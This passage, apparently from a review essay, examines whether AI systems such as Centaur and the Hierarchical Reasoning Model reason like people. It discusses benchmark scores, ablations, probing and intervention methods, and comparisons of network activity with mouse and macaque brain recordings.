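| A familiar task with a new story (magic carpets, not spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A choice between three options, when training had two or more than three | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a subject absent from training | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

For new participants, Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to what the person did, compared with 57% for the specialised models. It beat them in all but one experiment. Its uncertainty about a choice was also a better predictor of people's response times than Llama's.

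#### What the critics found

In most of these tests, Centaur's input for predicting each choice includes everything the participant has done so far. People tend to repeat themselves or alternate, so their past choices help predict the next one even without any information about the task. Xie and Zhu found in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that Centaur still beat the specialised models when they removed the task and kept the choices. When they removed the choices from other tasks, Centaur did worse than those models.

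Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, made similar changes to the four tasks that Centaur predicted best. Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the tasks when it was given only the sequence of choices, and on all four when only the instructions were removed. It also beat them on all four when it was given false instructions to always answer J, although a model that obeyed those instructions would have predicted people's choices badly. Every change made Centaur's predictions worse, however, so it does use some information about the task. The false instructions are also a questionable test, because Centaur was trained to predict recorded choices, not to obey unusual commands.

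Part of Centaur's lead over the specialised models may also come from adjusting to individual habits. Binz and colleagues fitted each specialised model with one set of parameters for all participants, whereas Centaur can adjust to each person as it processes their choices. A fairer comparison would let the specialised models adjust to each person too.

A harder test is to let Centaur make all the choices itself. Binz and colleagues did this for three experiments. In one, a choice between two slot machines, Centaur earned about as much as people (54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8) and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports less human-like results. When the better option in a learning task became the worse one, Centaur sometimes failed to adapt at all. On a card-sorting task outside its training data, it kept following outdated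 rules more than people do, and a specialised model predicted human choices better than Centaur did.

Centaur can also do things that people cannot. Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested its short-term memory. ArnoldIT's *The Human Mind in Software* (2025), quoting a news report from *Science*, says that Centaur recalled up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven. Its reaction times also differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Under Firestone's approach, a larger memory would not count against a machine if the claim were only about its competence. But Binz and colleagues say that Centaur can simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in natural language, and a digit-recall test is one.

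Bowers and his co-authors value the dataset, but argue more broadly in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that predicting behaviour successfully does not explain it, and that Centaur has not faced tests severe enough to expose its failures. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, similarly considers Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and notes that its developers toned down an earlier claim to have built the first unified model of human cognition.

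The *Nature* paper partly answers the complaint about explanation. Binz and colleagues used Centaur to improve a simple theory of how people choose between two products rated by experts. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted but the theory did not, and found that people sometimes trusted one good expert over several worse ones. After they revised the theory, it fitted the data as well as Centaur did and remained easy to understand. This shows that Centaur can help researchers find an explanation, although the explanation itself is the revised theory.

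Centaur was trained on human answers, including people's errors, so human-like errors are to be expected from it. The same errors would be much better evidence of a shared way of reasoning in a system trained only on puzzles and correct solutions, because that system could not have copied them.

### Must a human-like system make human mistakes?

Language models have at times become less like people as they improved. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* describes tests with 150 problems designed to tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In one, a colony doubles in size every day and reaches full size in 60 days, and the question is when it was half that size. The tempting answer is 30 days, but the right one is 59. Early, small models mostly gave answers that were neither right nor tempting. Larger ones tended to give the tempting answer, as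 people do, but this tendency disappeared in ChatGPT.

ChatGPT did not necessarily stop reasoning like a human when it stopped making this mistake. A person who has learned to spot the trap, or who works out the answer on paper, still reasons like a human. There is also little reason to require a system to make the slips that people make when they are tired or short of memory. In Firestone's terms, such slips reflect limits on performance and need not reveal anything about competence.

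Systematic mistakes are more plausibly part of human reasoning. If people accept a bad argument because they judge it partly by its conclusion, a system that uses the same method should accept it too, at least under similar conditions. Education reduces such mistakes but does not remove them. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study in which even academic mathematicians solved less than half of the abstract card problems. A system that solves all of them probably uses a different method, or the same method with better checks.

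Whether the system must make human mistakes depends on which claim its makers want to defend. Behavioural likeness requires such mistakes, because the claim is that the system answers as people do, including when they are wrong. A system that never fails can still have process likeness, but its right answers cannot show this. To test for process likeness, its makers could limit its memory or number of steps and predict which mistakes will appear. Suppose they restrict a hippocampus-like memory to seven items, and the system begins to fail the same long puzzles as people and give the same wrong answers. If a transformer with an equally tight limit fails different puzzles, the makers have good evidence that their system resembles people in a way that an ordinary transformer does not.

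## Looking inside the system and comparing it with the brain

Behaviour gives only indirect evidence of how a network reaches its answers. A tester who wants direct evidence has to examine the network's internal states, which are the lists of numbers that each layer or pass feeds to the next. These states are easy to record but hard to interpret, and a tester who searches hundreds of numbers for signs of a plan will probably find some even if there is no plan.

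### Readable information and information that the network uses

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from an internal state. For the toy network that fills a two-by-two grid with one colour, a tester could record the state after each layer and train a probe to identify the colour. If the probe is right on new puzzles, the state contains the colour. But the input contains it too, and the later layers may not use it.

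In a causal intervention, the tester changes a state inside the system and checks whether the output changes as predicted. One version, activation patching, copies a state from one run of a model into another. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) used it on small logic problems in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In one problem, A is true, B is false, and C stands for "not A or not B", so C is true. In a second version, B is also true, which makes C false. The tester runs the model on the second version but replaces its state at one word and one layer with the corresponding state from the first. If the answer moves from "false" towards "true", the answer depends on something in that state.

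With this and a related method, Chen and colleagues found that four ordinary language models use the facts mainly in their early layers, the logical expression in the middle layers, and the question in the late layers. This order stayed the same when the expression came before the facts, so it does not simply follow the prompt's order. The analysis covers only problems that a model answered correctly in both versions, and it does not explain the models' failures.

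Nearly any large change to a network's internal state will hurt its performance somewhat, so an intervention needs a random control. If removing the information about colour lowers the score by five points, and removing an equal amount of randomly chosen information lowers it by the same amount, the drop is not evidence that the network uses colour.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
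|---|---|---|
| A probe beats a constant guess | The state contains the information | The network may never use it |
| Changing the state changes the answer | The network uses something in that state | Any disturbance might have the same effect |
| The change has more effect than random changes of the same size, and in the predicted direction | The network uses that particular information | People may use it differently or not at all |

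### Readable rules in HRM

Rodrigues and Kang applied all of these methods to HRM in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*. A single-state recurrent transformer did about as well as HRM on Sudoku, so HRM may not need its two levels to get its score. The internal tests can still show what the trained HRM does with those levels.

The probes' accuracy at detecting whether a Sudoku digit clashed with another in its row, column or box rose from about 74% after HRM's first pass to 87–88% after its last. In mazes, a probe detected whether HRM's route was valid with 95.7% accuracy.

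Some of these figures are less impressive than they look. The probe for whether HRM had filled a Sudoku cell correctly scored 82.5%, but HRM fills about 82% of cells correctly, so always answering "correct" would score almost as well. Similarly, about 93% of HRM's final maze routes are valid, so always answering "valid" would score about 93%. The tables of probe results don't include these baselines, which makes it hard to tell how much information the probes extract from the states.

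Rodrigues and Kang then removed what the probes had read. A linear probe calculates a weighted sum of the numbers in a state $z$, and its weights define a direction $\hat{w}$ (scaled to length 1). The intervention deletes the part of the state that lies along this direction:

$$z \leftarrow z - (z^{\top}\hat{w})\,\hat{w}.$$

Deleting the direction (1, 0) from the state (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). On Sudoku and mazes, deleting the probes' directions had little effect, and no more than deleting the same number of random directions.

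This result does not show that HRM ignores the rules, because HRM's state has 512 numbers for each cell and the same information may be readable along several directions. When Rodrigues and Kang retrained the Sudoku probes from different random starts, the new directions had a similarity of only about 0.71 to the old ones, where 1 means identical. For dead ends in mazes, the directions in the high-level network were almost unrelated (0.02). A stronger test would keep training new probes and deleting their directions until no probe could beat a constant guess. If HRM still solved as many puzzles as it did after the same number of random deletions, researchers could fairly conclude that HRM does not need the information.

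The team also tried a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each state as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Switching off the 50 most active features lowered HRM's accuracy on Sudoku cells by about 3.6 points, compared with about 3.4 points for 50 random features. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that HRM's computation is spread widely across its state.

Both interventions also replaced HRM's state with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction of it, so another possible explanation is that the reconstruction alone caused most of the damage. Switching off the random features should have done little if they came from the whole dictionary. Of its 2,048 features, 1,799 were active less than 0.1% of the time or never, so only about six of the 50 random features would have been active more often than that. Reconstructing the state with every feature left on would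 show how much damage the reconstruction does by itself.

### Two networks that change jobs

HRM has a supposed planner, H, and a faster network, L. To test what each holds, Rodrigues and Kang replaced the states of H and L, one at a time, with states from a different puzzle.

In Sudoku, the solution was in H. Replacing H's state at the last pass lowered accuracy from 78.3% of cells to under 12%, about what an unrelated Sudoku solution would score, since it would match the right one in about a ninth of its cells by chance. HRM reads its answer from H, so a large effect at the last pass was almost guaranteed, and the result for an early pass is more informative. Replacing H's state at step 4 of 15 still lowered accuracy by 60.6 points, although HRM had many passes left and received the original puzzle again in each one. Replacing L's state at the same step lowered accuracy by only 2.3 points.

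In mazes, L held the developing route. Replacing L's state from step 4 onwards lowered the share of valid routes by 43 to 56 percentage points, while replacing H's state had little effect until the last pass, when it lowered the share by 26 points.

Erasing the states gave different results. Setting H to zero at every pass lowered the score in mazes by 32.5 points, while setting L to zero lowered it by only 8.5. A likely reason is that HRM can rebuild a missing route from H and the maze itself, whereas a state from another maze gives it a wrong route to follow. In Sudoku, erasing either network's state at every pass lowered the score by 19.3 points, leaving HRM with about 62% of cells right, close to the score of the ordinary single-pass transformer. So L matters in Sudoku too, even though HRM can recover from losing L's state once.

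The choice of accuracy measure also matters. When HRM solved mazes, erasing either state changed per-cell accuracy by less than one point, because most cells are walls and open squares that HRM copies from the input. A tester who measured only per-cell accuracy would have concluded that neither state was important.

HRM is trained separately for each kind of puzzle, so in these experiments the same design learned a different division of labour each time, and no single network switched jobs. This makes it hard to defend calling H a "planner" in general. Even for Sudoku, HRM's makers would need to show that H holds something more abstract than the developing answer, such as which part of the grid to work on next.

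### Guessing or refining

Rodrigues and Kang describe HRM's method as iterative refinement, improving a solution over repeated passes while taking the rules into account. Wang and colleagues looked at HRM's intermediate answers and thought its approach to Sudoku resembled a depth-first search, which follows one possibility until it fails and then backs up. Ren and Liu (2026) conclude in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* that HRM appears to guess.

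Part of their evidence comes from extremely easy puzzles, which they made by blanking one row or even one cell of a completed Sudoku. HRM held on to the right answer only about 75% of the time. Sometimes it solved the puzzle in the first two passes and then changed its answer to a wrong one. More rarely, it never found the answer, even with one cell missing.

Ren and Liu trace this failure to HRM's learning rule, which corrects each pass separately. The mathematical justification for the rule depends on the state no longer changing once HRM has found the solution. HRM has to learn to keep the state stable, but its training puzzles were all extremely hard, so it had little training on nearly complete grids. When Ren and Liu added partly solved copies of the puzzles to the training data, the failure disappeared.

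Ren and Liu also followed HRM through individual hard puzzles. The error usually fell quickly at first and then stayed level for many passes. After that, it either dropped to zero almost at once or never reached zero. While the error was level, HRM's state often stayed near a wrong answer that broke fairly few rules. In an example they mapped in detail, moving from this answer to the right one meant first breaking slightly more rules, which may be why HRM gets stuck.

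Sudden solutions can produce the curves that Rodrigues and Kang published, in which the number of wrong cells falls steadily over 16 passes, because those curves are averages over many puzzles. If ten puzzles each start with 20 wrong cells and HRM completely solves one of them at each pass, the average falls smoothly from 20 to 18, then 16, and so on down to zero, although no puzzle is ever partly solved. Ren and Liu found both a smooth average and jumps in single puzzles in their own data.

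Other averages have the same limitation. Rodrigues and Kang froze H's state partway through and found that freezing it early lowered the score by up to 9.1 points, while freezing it later lowered it less. This would happen if HRM refined every answer gradually, but also if more puzzles had already made their jump by the later pass. To distinguish the two, a tester needs to plot each puzzle's errors separately.

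The single-puzzle curves for Sudoku are evidence against a purely gradual account, but "guessing" is too strong a description. Blind guesses would almost never solve a Sudoku with 50 empty cells, and a wrong answer that breaks few rules reflects some knowledge of them. Each pass also runs the two networks six times in total, with four layers each time, so a jump between passes may consist of smaller steps within a pass. People can also get stuck on a Sudoku for a long time until one digit makes the rest easy.

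Failure on a nearly complete grid is better evidence against human-like reasoning. A person who can solve extreme Sudokus can fill in one empty cell, and would have no reason to erase the answer afterward. The failure counts against the original trained network more than against the design, because changing the training data fixed it. After that change, HRM also went through nearly identical sequences of states on puzzles with the same row blanked, whatever their digits, as one would expect if it had learned a more general rule.

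### HRM and the mouse cortex

Wang and colleagues also compared HRM's states with activity in the mouse cortex. In mice, activity in higher areas varies in more independent ways than activity in lower, sensory areas. Neuroscientists measure this with the participation ratio,

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

The numbers $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the activity's covariance matrix. Each one measures how much the activity varies along one of a set of perpendicular directions. If four eigenvalues are 1, 1, 1 and 1, the ratio is 16/4 = 4, because the activity varies equally in four directions. If they are 7, 1, 1 and 1, the ratio is 100/52, or about 1.9, because most of the variation lies along one direction.

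When a trained HRM solved 100 Sudokus, the participation ratio was 89.95 in H and 30.22 in L. H's value was 2.98 times L's, which Wang and colleagues call a close match to the ratio of 2.25 they cite between higher and lower areas of the mouse cortex. An untrained HRM with random parameters had nearly equal values, 40.75 in H and 42.09 in L, so the difference comes from training and not from the wiring alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that this difference may help explain HRM's success, but stress that the evidence is correlational.

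They did not include a trained network without the hierarchy, so the comparison cannot show that the hierarchy causes the likeness to the mouse. A tester could train two networks that update at the same speed, or compare the early and late layers of a single-state recurrent transformer. If these networks also showed a ratio near 3, the likeness would be a result of learning Sudoku. This is a real possibility. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine network designs with activity in a human visual area, and all nine predicted it well after training and fitting to the brain data.

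Wang and colleagues contrast HRM with conventional deep networks, whose last layer often collapses to a few directions of variation. But this collapse is typical of networks that sort inputs into a limited number of categories. A network that produces 81 digits needs to keep more variation, whatever its design.

The swapped-state experiments suggest a simpler explanation for H's high participation ratio. In Sudoku, H holds the solution, and 100 different solutions vary in many ways. If this is the reason, the difference between H and L should shrink or reverse in an HRM trained on mazes, where L holds the developing route. A cortex-like hierarchy should give H the higher ratio in both tasks. Wang and colleagues' comparison uses participation ratios from Sudoku alone.

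The close numerical match is also weaker evidence than it seems. HRM has only two networks, so if the order were random, H would still have the higher value half the time. The participation ratio also depends on how the data are processed. When Rodrigues and Kang averaged H's state over all the cells of a Sudoku, just two directions accounted for 57% of the variation, so the participation ratio of these averaged states can be at most about 6. The two analyses used different trained networks and are not directly comparable, but one pair of similar ratios is not enough evidence when the measure can change this much with the method.

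### The grid-cell dispute

Neuroscientists have argued over a similar case. Grid cells are neurons that fire whenever an animal is at one of many places arranged in a triangular grid. Several teams trained networks on path integration (tracking one's position from one's own movements) and found units with similar patterns. These results seemed to show that grid cells arise naturally in any system that learns the task.

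Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete challenged this conclusion in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained networks with many settings and found that most learned to track their position, but few developed grid-like units. The grids depended on particular choices, especially the pattern of activity that researchers trained the network to produce to represent position. They argued that the earlier researchers had effectively built the result into their networks.

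Sorscher, Mel and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022). They argued that their earlier theory had already specified the conditions under which grids should appear, and that in the new experiments grids appeared under those conditions and no others.

Both sides can accept that path integration alone is not enough to produce grids. They disagree over whether the additional conditions are arbitrary settings or reasonable hypotheses about the brain. If they are hypotheses, they need evidence from the brain other than the grids themselves. For HRM, a tester could similarly vary the sizes of the two networks, their speeds and the random start, and report how often a ratio like the mouse's appears. If the ratio appears only with a few settings, the makers should explain why those settings correspond to the cortex.

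### Predicting brain activity in both directions

A more common way to compare a network with a brain is to show both the same pictures and try to predict each neuron's response from a weighted sum of the activity of the network's units. Vision networks predict these responses well enough that many researchers call them brain-like. Kohitij Kar, a neuroscientist at York University in Canada, points out in *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (York University, 2026) that scientists had mostly tested the prediction in one direction, from the network to the brain.

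The comparison should test both whether the network predicts brain activity and whether brain activity predicts the network. For example, a neuron might respond only to an object's size, while a network has one unit for size and another for background texture. The size unit would predict the neuron's activity perfectly, but the neuron's activity could not predict the texture unit, which may be essential to the network's answers.

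In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) tested how well artificial networks predict neurons' responses and how well the neurons predict the networks' units. They used recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area involved in recognising objects. The test used 1,320 pictures showing ten kinds of object, plus 300 in other styles such as outlines and drawings, according to Футуро's Ukrainian news report *Штучний інтелект, можливо, працює не так, як людський мозок*. The best networks explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses, but the neurons often failed to predict the networks' units. Between monkeys, predictions worked equally well in both directions.

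The comparison between monkeys is an important control because it makes poor recordings an unlikely explanation. It may not rule out every effect of sample size, because a recording covers only a small part of the area. *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), from the same research, used 288 recording sites in two macaques. Some of the unpredictable units may therefore match neurons that nobody recorded. But the units that were predictable from the neurons were also more relevant to behaviour, which suggests that the distinction between predictable and unpredictable units is meaningful.

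Two other studies show that a successful prediction can mislead. *Monkey See, Model Knew* (2025) reports that models trained only on text help predict how visual cortex responds to pictures in macaques, with results very similar to those in humans. Macaques have no language, so such predictions don't establish what some researchers had suggested from the human results, that human visual cortex is organised in a language-like way. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) reports differences between leading models that had appeared to predict brain activity equally well. The differences emerged when researchers used the models to create images intended to control how strongly neurons fired, then recorded neurons in monkeys viewing those images.

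Neuroscientists disagree about whether models that predict brain responses will help them understand how brains work, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026). The objection to relying on prediction, according to The Transmitter's *Trading places*, is that explaining a mechanism requires measuring and manipulating its parts. This objection would also apply to HRM if its states predicted activity in a mouse's cortex. The York study concerns vision, so it does not directly test models of reasoning, but a tester can use its two-way method whenever a system attempts the same task as people or animals.

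### Brain-like modules in ordinary language models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports that six ordinary language models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, have separate groups of units for language, mathematics and understanding people, much as the human brain does. Finding such groups in a neuro-inspired system would therefore not by itself show that its design produced them.

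Han and colleagues used 46 tasks in four domains, each corresponding to a different network in the human brain: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Every problem had a slightly altered twin with a different answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each artificial neuron, they multiplied the change in its activity between the twins by how sensitive the answer was to that neuron. If a neuron's activity differs by 2, and each unit of activity adds 0.3 to the model's preference for the right answer, the neuron scores 0.6. This estimates the effect of patching each neuron without patching them one at a time.

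Han and colleagues then compared the top 0.1% of neurons for each pair of tasks. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Because the scores are only estimates, they also intervened directly, replacing the activity of one task's top neurons with those neurons' activity on the altered twin. Accuracy on other tasks in the same domain fell by 25.9 points on average, compared with 2.5 points for tasks in other domains.

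| Domain of the disrupted neurons | Fall on other tasks in the domain | Fall on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | under 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, which could explain some of the overlap. To check this, Han and colleagues ran the analysis on GPT-2, an old model that can represent the meanings of such words but did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. It showed a division between language and everything else, but not between the three kinds of reasoning. The division between kinds of reasoning therefore seems to depend on the model being able to solve the problems. Even two tasks in the same domain share only a minority of their most important neurons, so the division is far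 from complete.

The likeness to the brain is less certain than the existence of the groups. Han and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested many of the tasks on people in a brain scanner, so they assigned these tasks to brain networks based on what each network generally does. Two systems can also divide their work the same way but do each part differently. Dolan (2026), in *Human brains track who did what to whom*, describes a brain-imaging study of sentences whose meaning depends on word order, such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". The results suggest that language models organise the meanings of such sentences quite differently from people.

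No part of these models was based on the brain, so separate modules in a neuro-inspired system would be evidence for its design only if they matched the brain's modules more closely than a conventional model's do. That comparison would have to use tasks that people have also performed in a brain scanner.

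## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model tested from claim to verdict

HRM's makers have claimed that it reasons, that it reasons as people do, and that its brain-inspired design is the cause. In the July 2025 press release launching the model, Sapient Intelligence (2025) quoted its chief executive, Guan Wang, as saying that HRM "actually thinks and reasons like a person". The company also published the code, so outsiders could run HRM on hidden tasks, remove parts of it and build competing models from the remaining parts.

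### The scores behind the claim

HRM attracted attention because a model with 27 million parameters, trained on about 1,000 original examples of each kind of puzzle, scored higher than well-known language models. The table shows the percentage of puzzles each model solved. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, collected these figures from the HRM paper.

| Test | HRM | Transformer of the same size ("Direct pred") | o3-mini-high | DeepSeek R1 |
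|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 40.3 | 21.0 | 34.5 | 15.8 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Sudoku-Extreme | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Maze-Hard | 74.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The Sudokus are hard. A fast conventional solver has to guess and back up an average of 22 times per puzzle, compared with 0.45 times for a recent handmade collection. Wang and colleagues counted a maze as solved only if HRM found the shortest route, and they made sure that no test Sudoku was a disguised copy of a training Sudoku. So HRM did more than memorize puzzles and their answers. But the test puzzles were the same type and difficulty as the training puzzles, which makes this the least demanding kind of held-out test.

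The announcement overstated two of these scores. Both the paper's abstract and the press release describe HRM as nearly perfect on hard Sudokus and mazes after training on about 1,000 examples, but with that many examples it solved 55.0% of the Sudokus and 74.5% of the mazes. It was nearly perfect on Sudoku only after training on 3.8 million puzzles.

HRM was trained on the same types of Sudoku and maze puzzles used in the test, while the language models it was compared with attempted them without such training. The language models' scores of zero show that general models of early 2025 could not solve these puzzles in text. These scores are poor evidence that HRM reasons better in general, since HRM cannot attempt any other task without new training.

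### HRM on hidden tasks

ARC Prize published its own tests on 15 August 2025. It roughly reproduced HRM's 41% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1, then ran HRM on 100 semi-private tasks, where it scored 32%. A model tuned too closely to the public tasks might have scored 10% or less, so ARC Prize took 32% as a sign that HRM had learned something real. The nine-point drop could be due to chance.

HRM's score on hidden tasks changes its comparison with o3-mini-high. Wang and colleagues compared HRM's 40.3% on public tasks with o3-mini-high's 34.5% from ARC Prize's leaderboard, which ranks commercial models on hidden tasks. On hidden tasks, HRM scored 32%, slightly lower than o3-mini-high, but 100 tasks are too few to distinguish the two. HRM still scored higher than DeepSeek R1.

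HRM scored 2% on the hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-2, which is two or three tasks out of 120. Sapient Intelligence had advertised 5% on the public tasks. The difference could easily be due to chance, but both scores are very low, and ARC Prize did not consider 2% meaningful progress.

The run on version 1's hidden tasks took more than nine hours and cost $148.50, or about $1.48 per task. It was long and expensive for such a small model because HRM has to train on the demonstrations of the hidden tasks before it can answer them.

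### Why two transformer baselines disagreed

Wang and colleagues reported that HRM was more than twice as good as an ordinary transformer on ARC-AGI-1, though the published scores, 40.3% and 21.0%, make it slightly less than twice as good. When ARC Prize put a transformer of the same size in HRM's place, the transformer scored within about five points of HRM. Both teams used the same benchmark and the same number of parameters, so something else they changed must explain why the two gaps differ.

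ARC Prize kept the whole pipeline, including the refinement loop. Wang and colleagues describe their baseline too briefly to show whether it also had the loop, but its score is what one would expect without the loop. In the next table, the 21.0% is Wang and colleagues' baseline score, and the other figures are ARC Prize's results as Jolicoeur-Martineau reports them.

| | One pass | With the refinement loop |
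|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 21.0% | 35.7% |
| HRM | 19% | 39.0% |

The loop adds 15 to 20 points to either model. The two levels add nothing with one pass and about three points with the loop. ARC Prize also found that the two models scored about the same with only one pass. Wang and colleagues went from the top left of this table to the bottom right, changing the levels and the loop together, and credited the improvement to the hierarchy and the stopping rule.

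Even the small remaining gap may overstate how much the hierarchy helps. ARC Prize did not tune the transformer, and HRM does more computation with the same number of parameters. Either difference could account for a few points.

### What ARC Prize's ablations found

ARC Prize changed one part of the pipeline at a time and measured the effect on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1.

| Change | Effect |
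|---|---|
| Two passes in training, not one | Score rises by 13 points |
| Eight passes, not one | Score doubles |
| Always 16 passes in training, with no learned stopping | Score changes by a few points |
| More or fewer steps within the two levels | Score falls |
| 300 altered copies of each task, not 1,000 | Almost no change |
| 30 altered copies of each task | Score stays within about 4 points of the best |
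| Training only on the evaluation tasks' demonstrations | Score falls from 41% to 31% |

The loop matters most during training. ARC Prize trained one model with up to 16 passes, then allowed it only one pass in the test. It scored over 15 points more than a model trained with one pass. Further passes in the test added much less. If HRM reached its answers to ARC-AGI tasks by improving them over many passes, limiting it to one should have lowered its score far more.

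This agrees with Wang and colleagues' own finding that extra passes at test time helped HRM on Sudoku but hardly at all on ARC-AGI. They attributed the difference to ARC-AGI solutions needing only a few transformations. ARC Prize's result suggests another explanation, that the loop is mainly useful for training a network that then answers almost at once.

### Puzzle identifiers

The last ablation in the table needs some explanation because HRM, unusually, never receives an ARC-AGI task's demonstrations and test input together. A person works out the rule from the demonstrations and applies it to the test input.

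If a task has three demonstrations of a mirroring rule, HRM's software splits it into three exercises, each with one input grid and one output grid, and gives all three the same label, say "task 57". The label stands for a list of adjustable numbers that HRM receives along with the input grid. Training adjusts these numbers and the rest of the network until "task 57" makes HRM mirror the grid. In the test, HRM receives a new grid, and only the label "task 57" indicates the rule. Each rotated or recoloured copy of the task gets its own label.

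HRM therefore has to train on the demonstrations of the test tasks. The outputs it has to produce in the test never appear in its training data, so this is not label leakage. The demonstrations are part of the question, and every solver may use them. Wang and colleagues also describe this training in their paper.

HRM's 32% measures how well it can learn a rule through hours of training on a few examples and altered copies of them. It does not show that the trained model can find the rule in an unfamiliar task, which is the ability that BDH-CQ's 29.5% measures. HRM has no way to determine what to do with a task whose label was not in its training data.

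The labels also complicate the claim about HRM's size, because the advertised 27 million parameters cover only the networks. The training set has 960 ARC-like tasks with up to 1,000 altered copies of each, so HRM can need as many as 960,000 labels. Each label has a list of 512 adjustable numbers, for a total of up to about 490 million. HRM uses only one list at a time, so it still takes little compute to run, but the lists may hold much of what it learns about individual tasks.

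#### Learning from the evaluation tasks alone

The 960 tasks are the 400 evaluation tasks themselves, the 400 public training tasks and 160 tasks from ConceptARC. When ARC Prize trained HRM on only the evaluation tasks' demonstrations, the model still reached 31%, about three-quarters of its score with all 960 tasks.

ARC Prize concludes that HRM mostly memorises solutions to specific tasks. "Memorises" is too strong, because HRM has never seen the test outputs and has to apply what it learned to a new grid. HRM is better described as learning a separate rule for each task, with modest help from other tasks. A person who had solved 560 similar puzzles would probably draw more on them when solving the next one.

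Even the 31% may come partly from what HRM learned on other tasks, because it still trained on 400 of them together. ARC Prize suggests training a new HRM on each task alone, as Liao and Gu did with an earlier system that scored 21%. ARC Prize expects HRM would score about the same but had no time to test this.

ARC Prize discussed the labels with HRM's developers, who had tried showing the model the other examples of a task instead. They said this worked well on larger collections of ARC-like puzzles, but labels did much better on ARC-AGI, where examples are scarce. ARC Prize did not check this. Scarce examples are a sensible engineering reason to use labels, but HRM still got its score by the less human-like of the two methods.

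### Removing the high-level network

Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested the hierarchy more directly in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*. They removed the high-level network H and doubled the low-level network L from four layers to eight, which kept the total number of layers the same. The new network updates a single state at every step. It performed about as well as HRM or slightly better, and trained in 1 hour 48 minutes, compared with 4 hours 21 minutes for HRM.

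Ge and colleagues describe their version as equivalent to a plain eight-layer transformer. Wang and colleagues' baseline was also an eight-layer transformer of HRM's size, and it solved none of the hard Sudokus after training on 1,000 examples and only 16.9% after training on the full collection. The important difference is the loop around the network, as in the Sudoku comparison in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*.

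#### The learning rule

HRM's learning rule traces the error back through only the last state of each network, which was supposed to make it closer to what a brain can do. Ge and colleagues show that the rule closely resembles the training of diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators. A diffusion model learns to turn a noisy picture into a clean one, and each training step starts from some intermediate amount of noise. HRM similarly learns to turn an unfinished state into the finished answer, with each pass treated as a separate training step.

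The rule is not distinctive, because any diffusion model avoids tracing errors through its whole history in the same way. This does not make the rule less biologically plausible, but an older problem remains unsolved. The error still has to travel back through the layers of a transformer, and it is unclear whether a brain could do that.

#### Stopping early

Wang and colleagues compare HRM's stopping rule to the brain's switching between quick, automatic thinking and slow deliberation, and the press release presents this switching as one of HRM's abilities. HRM's published code uses the stopping rule only during training. In testing, HRM runs the maximum number of passes on almost every puzzle, so the published scores do not depend on the rule.

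Ge and colleagues changed the code so that HRM could stop early during testing as well as training. In the first version of their paper, they reported a benefit, which seemed to conflict with ARC Prize's finding that learned stopping made little difference. In the revised version, they withdraw this claim and conclude that running every pass gives the best results. The two teams no longer disagree, and they had measured different things, since ARC Prize varied the stopping rule during training. The rule saves a good deal of computation in training, but no results support it as a model of human deliberation.

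### A simpler successor

Jolicoeur-Martineau, then at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, rebuilt HRM without the biology. The result, TRM, has one network with two layers, where HRM has two networks with four layers each. It keeps two states, but with plainer descriptions. One is the current answer $y$, and the other is a set of working notes $z$. With $x$ for the puzzle, the same network $f$ updates both:

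$$z \leftarrow f(x + y + z) \ \text{six times}, \qquad y \leftarrow f(y + z) \ \text{once}.$$

TRM repeats this cycle three times in each pass and makes up to 16 passes. The input indicates which job the network has to do, because it includes the puzzle only when the network updates the notes. In training, TRM traces the error back through all seven steps of the last cycle, whereas HRM traces it back through two steps.

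With 7 million parameters, TRM solved 85.3% of the hard mazes, 44.6% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 7.8% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, scoring higher than HRM on all three. A 5-million-parameter version without attention solved 87.4% of the Sudokus. *ARC Prize 2025* lists the TRM paper as the first-place winner of the contest's paper awards.

The HRM paper has no ablation table, which Jolicoeur-Martineau criticises. TRM's shows what each choice contributed on Sudoku.

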